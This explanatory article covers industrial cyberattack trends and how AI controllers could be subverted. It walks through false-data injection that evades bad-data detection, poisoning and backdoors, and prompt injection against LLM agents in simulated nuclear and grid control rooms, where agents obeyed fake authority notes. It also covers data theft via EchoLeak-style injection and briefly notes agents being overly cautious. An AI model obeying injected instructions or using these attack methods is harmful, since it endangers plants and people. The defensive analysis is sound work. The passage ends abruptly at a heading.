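The usual figure for how rare physical attacks are comes from Waterfall Security Solutions. Its *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counts 57 attacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Waterfall sells hardware that isolates industrial networks, and the report recommends it. However, a falling count does not help sell that hardware, and the report lists every incident in an appendix where readers can check it. Peterson (2026), an industry commentator, praised Waterfall for leading with the decline and described the number of incidents as very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

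An incident qualifies if someone caused it deliberately, if it had a physical consequence in industry, building automation or transport, and if public sources establish it with high confidence. A production delay counts as a physical consequence. Attacks that affected only IT can also qualify, so the list includes the Jaguar Land Rover stoppage. It also includes a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea because a state had jammed its satellite navigation. The number of attacks that broke industrial equipment must therefore be far below 57.

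Most of the 57 were ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's computers and demand payment. States and hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) carried out 14, about twice as many as the year before. Some of these were crude. Intruders ran a Norwegian dam incorrectly for several hours and briefly stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant, apparently through controls exposed to the internet.

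The total fell because there were fewer ransomware attacks. In *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, Ginter writes that he cannot definitively explain this, and his team expects the number to rise again in 2026 and 2027. News from 2026 suggests a rise. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* mentions a British power plant that was offline for several days in August and a coordinated attack on more than 30 Minnesota water utilities that month. The next count may not include the French supermarkets, because Waterfall does not track retail stores.

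### Criminals can get paid without breaking anything

Most people who break into industrial companies want money, and wrecking machinery does not earn them any. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, the Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington argues that criminal groups avoid physical harm because hurting people is bad for business. Criminals can also demand a ransom to unlock a company's files, but they have nothing to offer the owner of a ruined compressor. Outlook India's *From France To Sweden* makes a similar point about the supermarkets, where nobody demanded a ransom and the damage was done before anyone at the shops noticed the warm freezers.

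Criminals also do not need Stage 2. The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Jaguar Land Rover showed that criminals can stop production by locking office computers, without knowing about pumps or robots. The profit motive therefore explains why criminals, the largest group of attackers, rarely damage equipment. States and hacktivists often want physical effects and do not expect payment, so their restraint needs a different explanation.

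### Process knowledge, and who is collecting it

The security company Kaspersky says those attackers rarely damage equipment because they lack the knowledge to do it. Its survey of the second quarter of 2026 covers roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations, of which only a handful reached machinery. Kaspersky, which also sells industrial security products, describes many attempts to interfere with automation as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Only "clumsy" refers to skill. A timid attacker may know what to do but fear the consequences, and a lazy one may have found that a crude attack was enough.

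Still, the history fits the explanation fairly well. The attackers who broke centrifuges and compressors understood the equipment, while those who had access but lacked that understanding mostly caused stoppages. Given the supermarket attacks, the explanation applies only to complicated or unusual equipment.

If knowledge is the main obstacle, the most worrying evidence is in Dragos's annual report for 2026. It finds that several groups, working independently and for different countries, have begun to map control loops, recording which sensor readings lead to which commands and what those commands move. BriefGlance's *Dragos Identifies Three New Threat Groups as OT Cyberattacks Escalate* says that one group, Kamacite, did this across US infrastructure, and that Dragos moved another, Voltzite, up to Stage 2 for manipulating the software on engineers' workstations. *Industrial Cyber Threats*,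 a summary of the report, describes a group that breaks in and then hands its access to more advanced attackers.

Dragos says this removes "the last practical barrier" between access and physical harm, and infers that these teams have orders to prepare to act. Dragos sells protection against such groups, so its interpretation warrants more caution than its observations. The same configuration files and alarm records would also be useful to a spy who wanted to copy a plant. Mapping a control loop also doesn't show that an attack on it will work, as Triton's developers discovered at a plant they had studied closely.

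US agencies have seen similar behaviour. Since at least March 2026, a group they believe is linked to Iran has been connecting to PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The FBI found that the group had copied project files, which contain the control programs, and had altered the data on operators' screens. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can now supply the missing knowledge.

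### Fear of retaliation

States probably hold back in part because the victim could respond in kind, as TechTarget suggests. A sense of what is permissible may also restrain them, though it did not prevent an attack on Israeli civilian water facilities in April 2020, which Israel blamed on Iran. A senior Israeli official told journalists afterward that "it is just not done", according to Crisis Group.

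If deterrence has kept attacks rare, they should become more common once countries are fighting, and to some extent they have. The Ukrainian blackouts happened during a conflict with Russia, and Ginter and colleagues link five of the 14 state and hacktivist attacks of 2025 to Russia's later invasion. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and Israel, Iran's energy minister said that a cyberattack had damaged water and electricity facilities, and he blamed Israel and the United States.

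The same war also suggests that fear is only part of the reason. Iran had little reason left to hold back against Israel, yet the head of Israel's cyber directorate said that Iranian hackers had not disrupted power grids, banks or hospitals. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that they had wiped the data of more than 50 small businesses and broken into dozens of security cameras. If he was right, good defences or the hackers' lack of ability must have protected the larger targets. But he had an obvious interest in saying so, and the food plant lost its compressors about two months later.

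France was a less obvious target than Israel. The French government says that a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried out the October attack and also operates as Cyber Isnaad Front, the persona in the food plant case. Some Iranian media dismissed the accusation as baseless. France summoned Iran's ambassador and promised to seek European sanctions (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*). It also requested international arrest warrants (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). The prospect of such a response, four weeks after an attack, may not deter a state much.

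### Attacks that nobody recognises

Physical attacks may also be less rare than they appear. Ginter and colleagues say their own count is certainly an underestimate, because companies keep incidents private and reliable news from war zones is scarce. Victims can also fail to recognise an attack, as happened at the smaller Polish plant. Contractors were working on site when the turbine stopped, so the company assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. The repairs had already deleted the controllers' logs, and the analysis took more than three months.

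CERT Polska disclosed that incident in August 2026, months after Waterfall had published its count and classed the Polish attacks as a near miss because the power stayed on. A deliberate turbine stoppage seems to meet Waterfall's criteria, so its 2025 count is probably too low by at least one. Other cases may never be explained, such as the refrigerator failures at military shops on at least six US bases in August 2026, whose cause Outlook India describes as unknown.

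Under-reporting probably hides few disasters, since explosions and long blackouts are hard to conceal. Short stoppages and premature wear are easier to miss, particularly when the attacker has tried to make them look natural. A shopkeeper notices a warm freezer within hours, but an engineer who gets a slightly wrong answer from a simulation will probably suspect the model. SentinelOne identified fast16 about two decades after it was built.

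## How could an AI controller be turned against the plant it runs?

Fast16 gave engineers wrong answers, but an engineer still had to act on them. An AI controller acts on its own answers, so an attacker who corrupts its readings, training data or instructions may be able to operate a pump without sending it a command. The attacker could also reach the AI through its supplier, or steal the AI's login and bypass the model.

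These routes need different kinds of access, and researchers have tested some far more than others. Whether any of them causes damage depends on a few conditions, which a water tank can illustrate.

### A tank that always reads 60 percent

Suppose an AI controller holds a tank at 60 percent full. An intruder makes the level sensor read one percentage point too low in the first hour, two in the second, and so on. Each time the reading drops below 60, the controller adds water until it returns to 60. After 30 hours the control room display still shows 60 percent, but the tank is 90 percent full.

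The high-level alarm stays silent because it uses the same sensor. A float switch with its own wiring doesn't rely on that sensor, so it still stops the pump when the water reaches 90 percent and lifts the float.

The tank overflows only if the controller accepts a false input, has the authority to act on it, and is not stopped by an independent limit, in this case the float switch.

Letting the AI only recommend pump speeds, not set them, would not help much, because an operator would see the same 60 percent on the display and have little reason to refuse a slightly faster pump. Operators add protection when they have a separate source of information, such as a gauge on the tank itself.

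Flow meters might also reveal the intrusion. If the tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, the false readings cause it to gain 10 cubic metres of water an hour. With 500 cubic metres an hour passing through, that is a 2 percent difference between inflow and outflow, which staff could mistake for meter error. Over 30 hours the difference adds up to 300 cubic metres, which is much harder to dismiss.

An ordinary PID loop would overfill this tank in the same way. AI could make the attack harder or easier. A model that has learned how flows affect the level might flag the reading as implausible, if someone has designed it to. But a model that the company regularly retrains on recent data might learn to treat the false readings as normal.

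### False readings that pass the checks

Power grids have long had a check for bad meter readings. A control centre uses a calculation called state estimation to find the condition of the grid that best fits the readings from many meters, some of which are faulty. If the fit is poor, the software raises an alarm. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an attacker can get around this check.

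They used a simplified linear model of a grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the unknown state of the grid, and *e* is the list of measurement errors. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the state, given the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The software calculates a best estimate of the state, *x̂*, and then the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the actual readings and the readings expected from that estimate. It raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

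Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, *a*, to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some list of numbers *c*, the best estimate moves to *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The residual does not change. The false readings are consistent with each other because they are what the meters would have shown if the grid had been in the false state.

A tank with two level sensors shows the same effect. If they read 60.2 and 59.8, the best estimate is 60 and each sensor is off by 0.2. Lowering one reading by 10 moves the estimate to 55 and leaves both sensors almost 5 points away from it, which should trigger an alarm. Lowering both by 10 moves the estimate to 50, and each sensor is again off by only 0.2.

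To carry out this attack, the attacker must know *H*, which Liu and colleagues say is generally hard to obtain, and must alter the right meters before the software uses their readings. However, the attacker may need to alter only a few. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 buses (the points where lines meet), 10 of the 1,122 meters were usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

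Other researchers soon replied that operators could protect some of the meters. The 2014 review *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* describes work on choosing which ones. The attacker cannot change a protected reading, so the entries of *Hc* for the protected meters must be zero. If those meters are enough to determine the whole state, the only solution is *c* = 0, which means no attack.

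One protected sensor is enough for the tank, which has only one unknown. The 300-bus grid has roughly one unknown per bus, so ruling out every such attack would take about 300 protected meters. Protecting a few meters can restore detection for a few important quantities, but not for the whole grid.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, applied this idea to AI. In the simulated local grid, an AI agent or other software asks to let solar installations export more power, which raises the voltage. A safety check first simulates the result and rejects any request that would push the voltage past its limit. But the check and the agent rely on the same estimate of the grid's condition, so false data can mislead both.

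The simulated attacker knew the grid model and controlled all the data that the 26 solar installations reported. Few other instruments measured the same things, so little contradicted a false report. In half of the attacks, the statistic that detects bad data rose by less than 1, when it was normally about 30 below its alarm threshold. Xia compared several versions of the check on 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the voltage limit:

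| Safety check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Grid simulation with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, after asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| The same, with four independent meters and a small trial step | 3% | 22% |

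The independent meters were customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter. The check could either add their four readings to the overall estimate or test directly whether each reading plus the predicted rise stayed below the limit. When Xia tuned both methods to reject the same share of safe requests, the first approved 32 percent of unsafe requests and the second 8 percent. The first did worse because the false reports largely outweighed the four unaltered readings in the overall estimate.

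Even with independent meters, an attack designed against the new check got 87 percent of unsafe requests through by distorting the check's prediction of the voltage rise. After Xia corrected the prediction, the best remaining attack got 20 percent through. An attacker with weaker access, who controlled only the data from the installations making the request, got 39 percent past the ordinary check.

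Xia's main test targets the safety check and applies whatever software makes the request. Other studies test attacks on the learned controller itself. A small change in input can sharply change a neural network's output, whereas a PID loop responds predictably to a wrong reading. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which readings to change. In simulations in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), false data cut a learned grid controller's average score by more than 75 percent and often made the grid fail, though some of the controllers' actions hardly changed.

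Random errors seem to do much less harm than deliberate attacks. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent running a small simulated grid kept it going for about 95 percent of the usual time under random disturbances. The two experiments used different grids and agents, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, operators who test a plant's AI only with random sensor noise would learn little about how it would handle a deliberate attack.

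Many of these experiments also assume an attacker with extensive knowledge or control. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) sorts earlier attacks on AI traffic signals by what the attacker must know and control. Most require knowing the model's internal values or the complete traffic state, or controlling many coordinated vehicles. The paper instead considers an attacker who sees only one approach road and can send a limited number of false reports, which it describes as the realistic case.

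All these results come from simulations, and none of the experiments fed false data to an AI controller in a working plant.

### Corrupting what the AI learns from

An attacker who feeds a controller false sensor readings must keep doing so for as long as the attack lasts. Data poisoning instead corrupts the records from which a controller learns, so that the company itself builds and installs the faulty controller. The attacker needs to change stored data, for example in the historian (the database that logs plant readings), but does not need access to the live sensors.

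A simplified tank shows how wrong records can produce a dangerous controller. Suppose engineers use past data to estimate how strongly the pump affects the water level. The controller then tries to remove the whole error in the next hour:

next error = (1 − true pump strength ÷ estimated pump strength) × current error

If the estimate is right, the next error is zero. But if someone has falsified the records so that the pump seems only 40 percent as strong as it is, the true strength is 2.5 times the estimate, and the next error is −1.5 times the current one. A level one point too low becomes 1.5 points too high, then 2.25 too low, then about 3.4 too high. Each correction makes the error larger, even though the formula is correct.

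*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) claims to be the first analysis of this threat to controllers that engineers design directly from data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) shows that an attacker who doesn't know which design method the engineers will use can still change stored data so that the resulting controller destabilises the physical system. The false records still look like something a real system could have produced. As with Liu and colleagues' false meter readings, consistency checks may therefore miss the attack.

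An unstable controller should be easier to spot than the data that produced it. The tank's level would begin to swing within hours, and a careful company would test the controller before letting it run the plant. The ENEOS system only gave advice for its first six months, which would probably have exposed a fault this obvious.

A backdoor is designed to survive such a trial. The attacker trains the model to behave normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in its input. According to *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), ordinary poisoning is often immediately evident, while backdoors are almost undetectable until someone activates them. In a plant, the trigger might be an unusual combination of readings. The attacker would need access once to influence the training and again to produce the trigger.

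The result closest to an industrial plant comes from *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026), which studied models of the kind that electricity companies use to find faults. Its backdoor worked even with only 10 percent of the training data poisoned. Such a model does not run equipment, but a plant may rely on it for warnings. Ten percent is also a lot of data to change unnoticed. For an AI like K-water's, with about three years of training data, it would be nearly four months of records.

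Backdoors in AI that directly controls machines have mostly appeared in experiments on robots. The tests listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) mainly use simulated robots and household tasks, with a few robot arms. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports a successful test on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its attack takes into account that a real-world attacker can usually change only some of a machine's sensor readings, which most earlier studies ignored. An attacker would face the same limit in a plant, but a small robot is very different from plant equipment such as a distillation column.

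### Instructions hidden in text

An attacker who cannot change sensor readings or training data may still be able to attack an AI agent built on a language model. The agent may read work orders, alarm messages, manuals and emails, and an outsider may be able to write some of that text and hide instructions in it. This attack is called prompt injection.

This can work because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, with no reliable boundary between them. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to keep them apart "instruction boundary collapse". For example, a maintenance report might include a sentence telling the agent that a pressure limit no longer applies. The agent should check that claim, but it may follow it as an order instead.

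*Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024) describes a design in which a language model agent controls industrial equipment. The agent's prompt contains a standard procedure, a log of recent events and the agent's role, such as operating a storage station. The agent uses these to generate the next command, so an attacker who could insert text into the event log could influence what the machinery does.

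*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a team of such agents resists pressure from outsiders. Five agents with different jobs ran the control room of a simulated nuclear power plant. Another AI wrote the attackers' messages, which were disguised as notices from regulators, requests from managers, advice from suppliers or output from a helper program. The attacker had up to ten turns per conversation and saw a summary of each message's effects. The simulator automatically counted an attack as successful if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions.

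The researchers replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, with one model filling all five roles in each session. The plant lost a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1 percent of sessions. The abstract says the attacks "reliably" push the team past a safety limit, which overstates a success rate of about one in ten. Still, 50 of the attacks worked against at least one model, though none worked against all four.

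In 94 of the 149 sessions, a simulated coolant leak was already under way when the attack began, but the leak doesn't seem to explain the failures. The published results can be separated by starting condition for two of the models. Together, those two lost a safety function in 13 percent of the sessions that started normally and 11 percent of those that started with a leak.

The replayed messages could not adapt to each team's replies. In a larger run with attacks generated separately for each model, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 percent of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent. Replayed attacks may therefore understate the risk, although the two sets of sessions also differed in other ways. Pretending to have authority worked best, succeeding in more than half of the sessions where it was tried against the Claude model. Adding ten layers of safeguards reduced one model's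 failures and slightly increased the other's.

The simulator represents a nuclear plant in text and does not reproduce reactor physics. All four models were relatively small. The results show that outsiders can persuade a team of AI agents to make unsafe decisions, but not how likely an accident would be at a real plant.

Xia obtained more reassuring results with newer models. On 4 November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 took over solar power decisions in the simulated grid. Their tools labelled the source of each piece of data, and the agents could consult independent meters. When false data made unsafe requests look safe, the agents usually checked the meters without being told to. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation, while a simple program that trusted the estimate approved all of the requests.

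A short note, presented as coming from the company managing the solar installations, then weakened this habit by saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. With so few cases, the differences between the models could be due to chance.

Xia's agents faced a single note, while the agents in the nuclear simulation faced up to ten turns of persuasion and could fail in more ways. Xia's better results therefore do not prove that newer models are safer in general. Xia's agents were also overly cautious, allowing only 68 to 76 percent of the extra solar power that would have been safe.

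No language model has been documented inside an industrial control loop, so injected text may be more likely to reach a plant through technical documents. Companies are starting to use language models to read these documents and write new ones, which engineers may then rely on. An instruction hidden in a supplier's data sheet could make the model omit a warning or change a limit in the new document. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) examines this risk and reports finding no earlier literature that directly discusses how such attacks affect industrial documents.

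### A compromised supplier or update

A supplier that trains, hosts or updates the model may already have the access that other attackers must work to obtain. Someone who breaks into the supplier could insert a backdoor or replace the model, and the plant would install the result as a normal product. If many plants use that product, a single break-in could affect all of them, much as one simple change worked at hundreds of French supermarkets.

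According to *PNAct* (2025), such an attack is possible when a company pays someone else to train its controller, or downloads a trained model and uses it directly. In either case, the attacker can add the backdoor before the company receives the model. The company would then have to find hidden behaviour in a system that passes ordinary tests.

An attacker could also compromise the AI through the software used to train it. The Japanese and Saudi control systems learned in simulators, because letting an untrained program experiment on a chemical plant would be dangerous. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack called Daze, in which a malicious simulator teaches the AI a backdoor. Earlier attacks often required complete control of the training process or deep access to the computer running it, but Daze works without seeing or changing the scores the AI learns from. It was demonstrated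 on a robot task based on the Turtlebot.

This result does not mean that the ENEOS or Aramco systems have such a weakness. Yokogawa made its own simulator for ENEOS and checked the trained AI against plant data. The risk is greater when a company uses an outside simulator that it cannot inspect. Checking the AI against plant data might still miss a backdoor if the trigger never appeared in those data.

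Cloud services create a more direct route, since an attacker who controls one might change the AI's output without altering the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that vendors' limited openness can hide functions that make outside connections or modify normal engineering work. Xia cites a 2025 study that disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in solar inverters and the cloud platforms of three major vendors, some of which could have let an attacker take over whole fleets of inverters. Those flaws were in ordinary connected equipment, and their discovery does not show that anyone has used them to damage a grid.

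No published experiment appears to have sent a malicious update from a supplier through an AI controller to industrial equipment. The robot studies test only the backdoor, and the inverter study covers only the connection. Whether an attacker could combine the two would depend on how the plant checks updates and what its other controls allow.

### Stealing the AI's login

The software that lets an AI change a plant's setpoints holds a password, digital key or similar credential that the control system accepts. Someone who steals the credential can send commands in the AI's name. Even a model that is accurate, well trained and resistant to prompt injection can't prevent this, because the attacker bypasses the model.

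The credential may sit on a server in the business network or with a cloud provider, which could be easier to reach than the control room. An old account left over from an AI trial could let attackers in, as the forgotten account at Colonial Pipeline did. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that traditional cybersecurity risks still apply to AI systems, as do access control, auditing and encryption.

The damage a thief could do depends on what the account is allowed to change. Local limits like those in Google's cooling system would also apply to a false instruction sent under the AI's name. If the account could also change those limits, they would offer little protection. If the AI only gives advice, an operator would still have to accept the thief's bad recommendation.

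Rerunning the model on the logged readings is more likely to reveal the use of a stolen login than falsified sensor readings, because the intruder's commands may differ from what the model would produce. However, a patient intruder with a copy of the model could choose commands close to its usual behaviour.

There seems to be no published experiment in which someone steals an industrial AI's credentials and uses them to cause physical harm. Lee and colleagues explicitly exclude legitimate operator credentials from their nuclear simulation. Researchers have probably not studied this route because it is already familiar. Attackers have used remote access to open circuit breakers in Ukraine, and no new theory is needed to explain what happens when someone steals an authorised account. It is less clear how much authority companies give their AI accounts, since they rarely publish this.

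### Has anyone done this to a working plant?

No public report appears to describe an attacker subverting a deployed AI controller through any of these routes. The known attacks on refrigeration systems, power grids and heating plants involved conventional controls. The experiments with AI used simulations, mathematical models or small robots. According to Xia, the US Department of Energy has released a testbed for evaluating AI agents in OT environments, which may allow more realistic tests.

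One likely reason for the lack of cases is that few targets exist yet. Attackers also have easier options. Someone who can log in to a refrigeration controller and change the temperature setting doesn't need to poison three years of training data.

An attack could also go unnoticed, because staff may mistake sabotage for a worn sensor or model drift. Xia notes that a malicious change to a grid's records looks the same as an accidental one. In the simulation, an accidental error about which of three electrical phases a solar installation used caused the ordinary safety check to approve 42 percent of unsafe requests.

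Investigators would need the readings an AI controller received, the model version that was running and the commands that reached the equipment to prove that someone had subverted it. They would also need independent measurements to check the readings. Repairs can destroy such records, as they did at the Polish heating plant.

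## How could an AI controller be used for espionage?

Copying a plant's data doesn't change the pump's speed, so it doesn't trigger the float switch that keeps the tank from overflowing or any alarm on the equipment. The AI needs much the same information whether it runs the pump or only recommends a speed, so limiting it to advice reduces the risk of sabotage far more than the risk of espionage.

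### Why an AI controller holds so much information

A PID loop needs one measurement and one setpoint, while an AI controller typically needs many live measurements, as well as past records from the historian to learn from. K-water's AI learned from such records, and Yokogawa also needed design information for the ENEOS column. An AI agent that helps engineers may also read manuals, wiring diagrams and work orders.

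Without AI, an intruder might have to gather this material from several departments. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* describes a "data aggregation risk", in which an attacker who combines pieces of information can do things that no single piece would allow. For example, a network diagram shows how to reach a compressor, operating records show what it can withstand, and a purchasing file shows that a replacement takes eight months to arrive. Someone with all three could pick the machine whose loss would stop the plant for longest.

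The British agency wants every company to keep a complete record of its OT equipment, and it considers that record a high-value target. The data collected for an AI controller would probably attract attackers for the same reason.

An AI project also creates more copies of OT data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles of operational technology cyber security* points out that intruders often get all the OT data they need without entering the well-protected OT network, because copies exist elsewhere. Engineers email files to outside experts, vendors and consultants keep their own sets, and antivirus software can send OT files out of the company for analysis. Training an AI may add a copy on the business network, another at the vendor and a third, in a different form, in the model itself.

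### What the two kinds of data reveal

CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) ask companies to protect two classes of operational technology (OT) data in particular. The first is engineering configuration data, such as equipment lists, network diagrams and logic diagrams, which describes how a plant is built and set up. The ACSC expects this data to stay the same for at least five years, and possibly for 20 or more. The second is ephemeral OT data, which consists of measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow that soon go out of date.

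Suppose a factory makes resin in a heated five-cubic-metre reactor, and an AI chooses the temperature. The table shows what a spy could learn from the AI's data.

| Data | Class | What it reveals | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end times of each batch | Ephemeral | Production volume: six batches a day make 30 cubic metres | Weeks or months |
| Temperature during a batch | Ephemeral | Part of the recipe: three hours at 140°C, then slow cooling | As long as the factory uses that recipe |
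| Logic diagram for the heating | Configuration | A safety limit: the steam valve closes at 180°C | Until engineers redesign the heating |
| Network diagram | Configuration | Which computers can change the setpoint | Until the company rebuilds the network |

A rival could learn from the batch times that output had fallen from six batches a day to four, perhaps before the company told its shareholders. The recipe could save the rival years of experiments. The 180°C limit would be useful mainly to a saboteur.

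Measurements can reveal information about customers too. A water company's flow readings might show when a nearby factory runs a night shift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions voltage and pressure levels as clues to what an organisation's customers are doing.

A single reading, such as a reactor temperature of 140°C at noon, is of little use to a spy a week later. But readings from a few hundred batches with the same temperature curve reveal a process that may not change for years, so they stay useful for much longer.

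CISA and ASD's ACSC add that training an AI on such data can preserve it "statistically" inside the model. The resin company might delete its old readings every month and still have a model that reflects them. The agencies therefore treat short-lived measurements as worth protecting, because they contain intellectual property and show patterns of activity.

### The vendor's connection

The simplest way for data to leave a plant is through a connection that its operator set up on purpose. The cloud-based cooling system that Google DeepMind (2018) described received its sensor readings this way, but Google owned both the data centres and the AI, so the readings stayed within one group of companies. A factory that buys a similar service sends its readings to the company that provides it.

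The vendor then has a detailed history of the plant, and anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems may get it too. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to find out where their training data is stored and whether the vendor's staff can access it from abroad. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on the company's own premises, and warn against giving sensitive data to models in a public cloud. Owners who do not want a vendor to train on their operating data need a contract that forbids it.

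Such a connection may also let someone into the plant's systems. The Australian guidance, in a passage quoted by ITOps Times, describes direct internet links that vendors use to collect data, install updates and reconfigure equipment. A spy who took over one of these links could use the same access for sabotage, unless the plant had equipment that only lets data out.

Manufacturers already share data of this kind to build AI. In September 2025, Siemens formed an alliance with machine tool makers including Trumpf, Grob and Heller. According to *Siemens and Machine Builders Agree on Data Alliance* (2025), the members will exchange engineering, manufacturing and machine data to help build an AI model for industry. *Data Alliance for the Future in Mechanical Engineering* (2025) reports that the machine data is anonymised and subject to strict security standards.

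Anonymising the data hides whose machine it came from, but it may not hide how the machine makes a part, which could be the valuable secret. Specialists who know each other's products might also still guess the source. The alliance shows that industrial data is sent to shared AI projects, but not that anyone has stolen it there.

### An agent that passes on what it reads

An AI agent can leak data to an attacker who never accesses the historian. Suppose the resin company has an agent that answers suppliers' emails and can look up production records. A supplier's message contains hidden instructions to include last month's batch temperatures in the reply. This is the prompt injection described in the previous section, but the attacker uses it to get information rather than to change the plant.

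The theft works only if the agent reads text that an outsider can write, has access to something secret and can send messages out. Removing any one of these conditions stops this particular leak. An agent that summarises alarms for the control room and cannot send anything outside the plant is a poor target, even if the hidden text fools it.

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on office software. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant, 365 Copilot. An attacker could have sent an email that made the assistant leak information from the recipient's files, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

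EchoLeak concerned emails and office documents, and the researchers did not use it to extract a plant's data. But language models in industry mostly run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant, and an assistant there might well have all three kinds of access.

### What a trained model gives away

Somebody who can question a model may be able to work out the rule it has learned. Take a very simple model that recommends a dose of coagulant for river water:

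dose = *a* × cloudiness + *b* × temperature + *c*

A spy who does not know *a*, *b* or *c* asks for three recommendations:

| Cloudiness | Temperature | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 22 |
| 20 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 24 |

Raising the cloudiness by ten units raises the dose by 8, so *a* is 0.8. Lowering the temperature by ten degrees raises the dose by 2, so *b* is −0.2. The first row then gives *c* = 17, and the spy has the whole formula. A real model has more inputs and a more complicated formula, so copying it would take many more questions, and the copy might only be approximate. If the company keeps a log, those questions could also stand out in it.

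Copying the rule reveals the company's method but not the records behind it. The spy can recover records only if the model has memorised some of them, as a decision tree can. A tree sorts past records into groups and answers with the average of the matching group. If a group contains only one record, the answer is exactly what an operator did on one day. K-water's random forests average many trees, which obscures individual records, though how well depends on how the engineers built the model.

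Language models can memorise long passages of their training text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of pieces word for word from GPT-2, an early language model, including people's names and phone numbers. A language model trained on a company's manuals might repeat a safety limit in the same way. The experiment used text from the web, so it does not show how much of a temperature curve an industrial control model would reproduce.

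Stealing the data is usually easier than reconstructing it from a model. Querying the model makes more sense for someone with no other access to the data, such as another customer of the same vendor.

### From the historian to a plan of attack

Stolen plant data can also be the first step towards sabotage. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cary and Cebul (2020) argue that the plant's data historian deserves extra protection for this reason.

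The argument starts from the time and money it takes to learn how a plant works. Attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before striking. Stuxnet's developers reportedly tested their malware on many of the machines used in enrichment, which must have been expensive. A machine-learning model of the plant could replace some of that work by letting attackers rehearse on a computer.

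Cary and Cebul base this on an experiment with a water treatment testbed, a small plant that researchers use for security tests. The researchers trained two kinds of machine-learning model to imitate the testbed, using only data from its historian. They then used a genetic algorithm to search for the settings that made a tank in the imitation overflow soonest. The algorithm tried random combinations, kept the best ones, and varied them to produce the next round. The researchers found 27 different attacks that made the simulated tank overflow, and further tests showed that attacks found this way also worked on the real testbed.

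This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, because the results carried over to physical equipment. However, the testbed had no mechanical protection separate from the computers, such as the float switch in the earlier example. If such a device has never had to act, a historian's records may not show it, and a model trained on those records would not include it. An attack that causes a flood in the model could then fail at the real plant because the switch stops the pump.

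Stolen data can also help hide an attack. Cary and Cebul describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained one neural network to generate false sensor readings and another to detect them. The two competed until the false readings could get past the intrusion detection system. On water treatment and gas pipeline testbeds, the false readings changed the water's quality and pushed the gas pressure above its safe limit without triggering an alarm. The method could fail against a more sensitive detector, and it affected only the equipment under one controller.

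In both experiments, the attacker would still have to get the data out, write commands in the equipment's own protocols and place the malware correctly. Cary and Cebul therefore expected machine learning to help states that could already attack industrial systems, but to do little for other attackers. They wrote that in 2020, before language models could do much programming, so they may have underestimated how much it would help those other attackers.

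An attacker may have even less work to do at a plant with an AI controller. The researchers had to build their own model of the testbed, but K-water already has predictive models of its plants, and Yokogawa has a simulator of the ENEOS column. Someone who stole one of these would get the company's own engineering work, possibly including corrections that are not in the raw records. The reasons for protecting the historian therefore also apply to the trained model and anything the company used to train it.

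### Volt Typhoon

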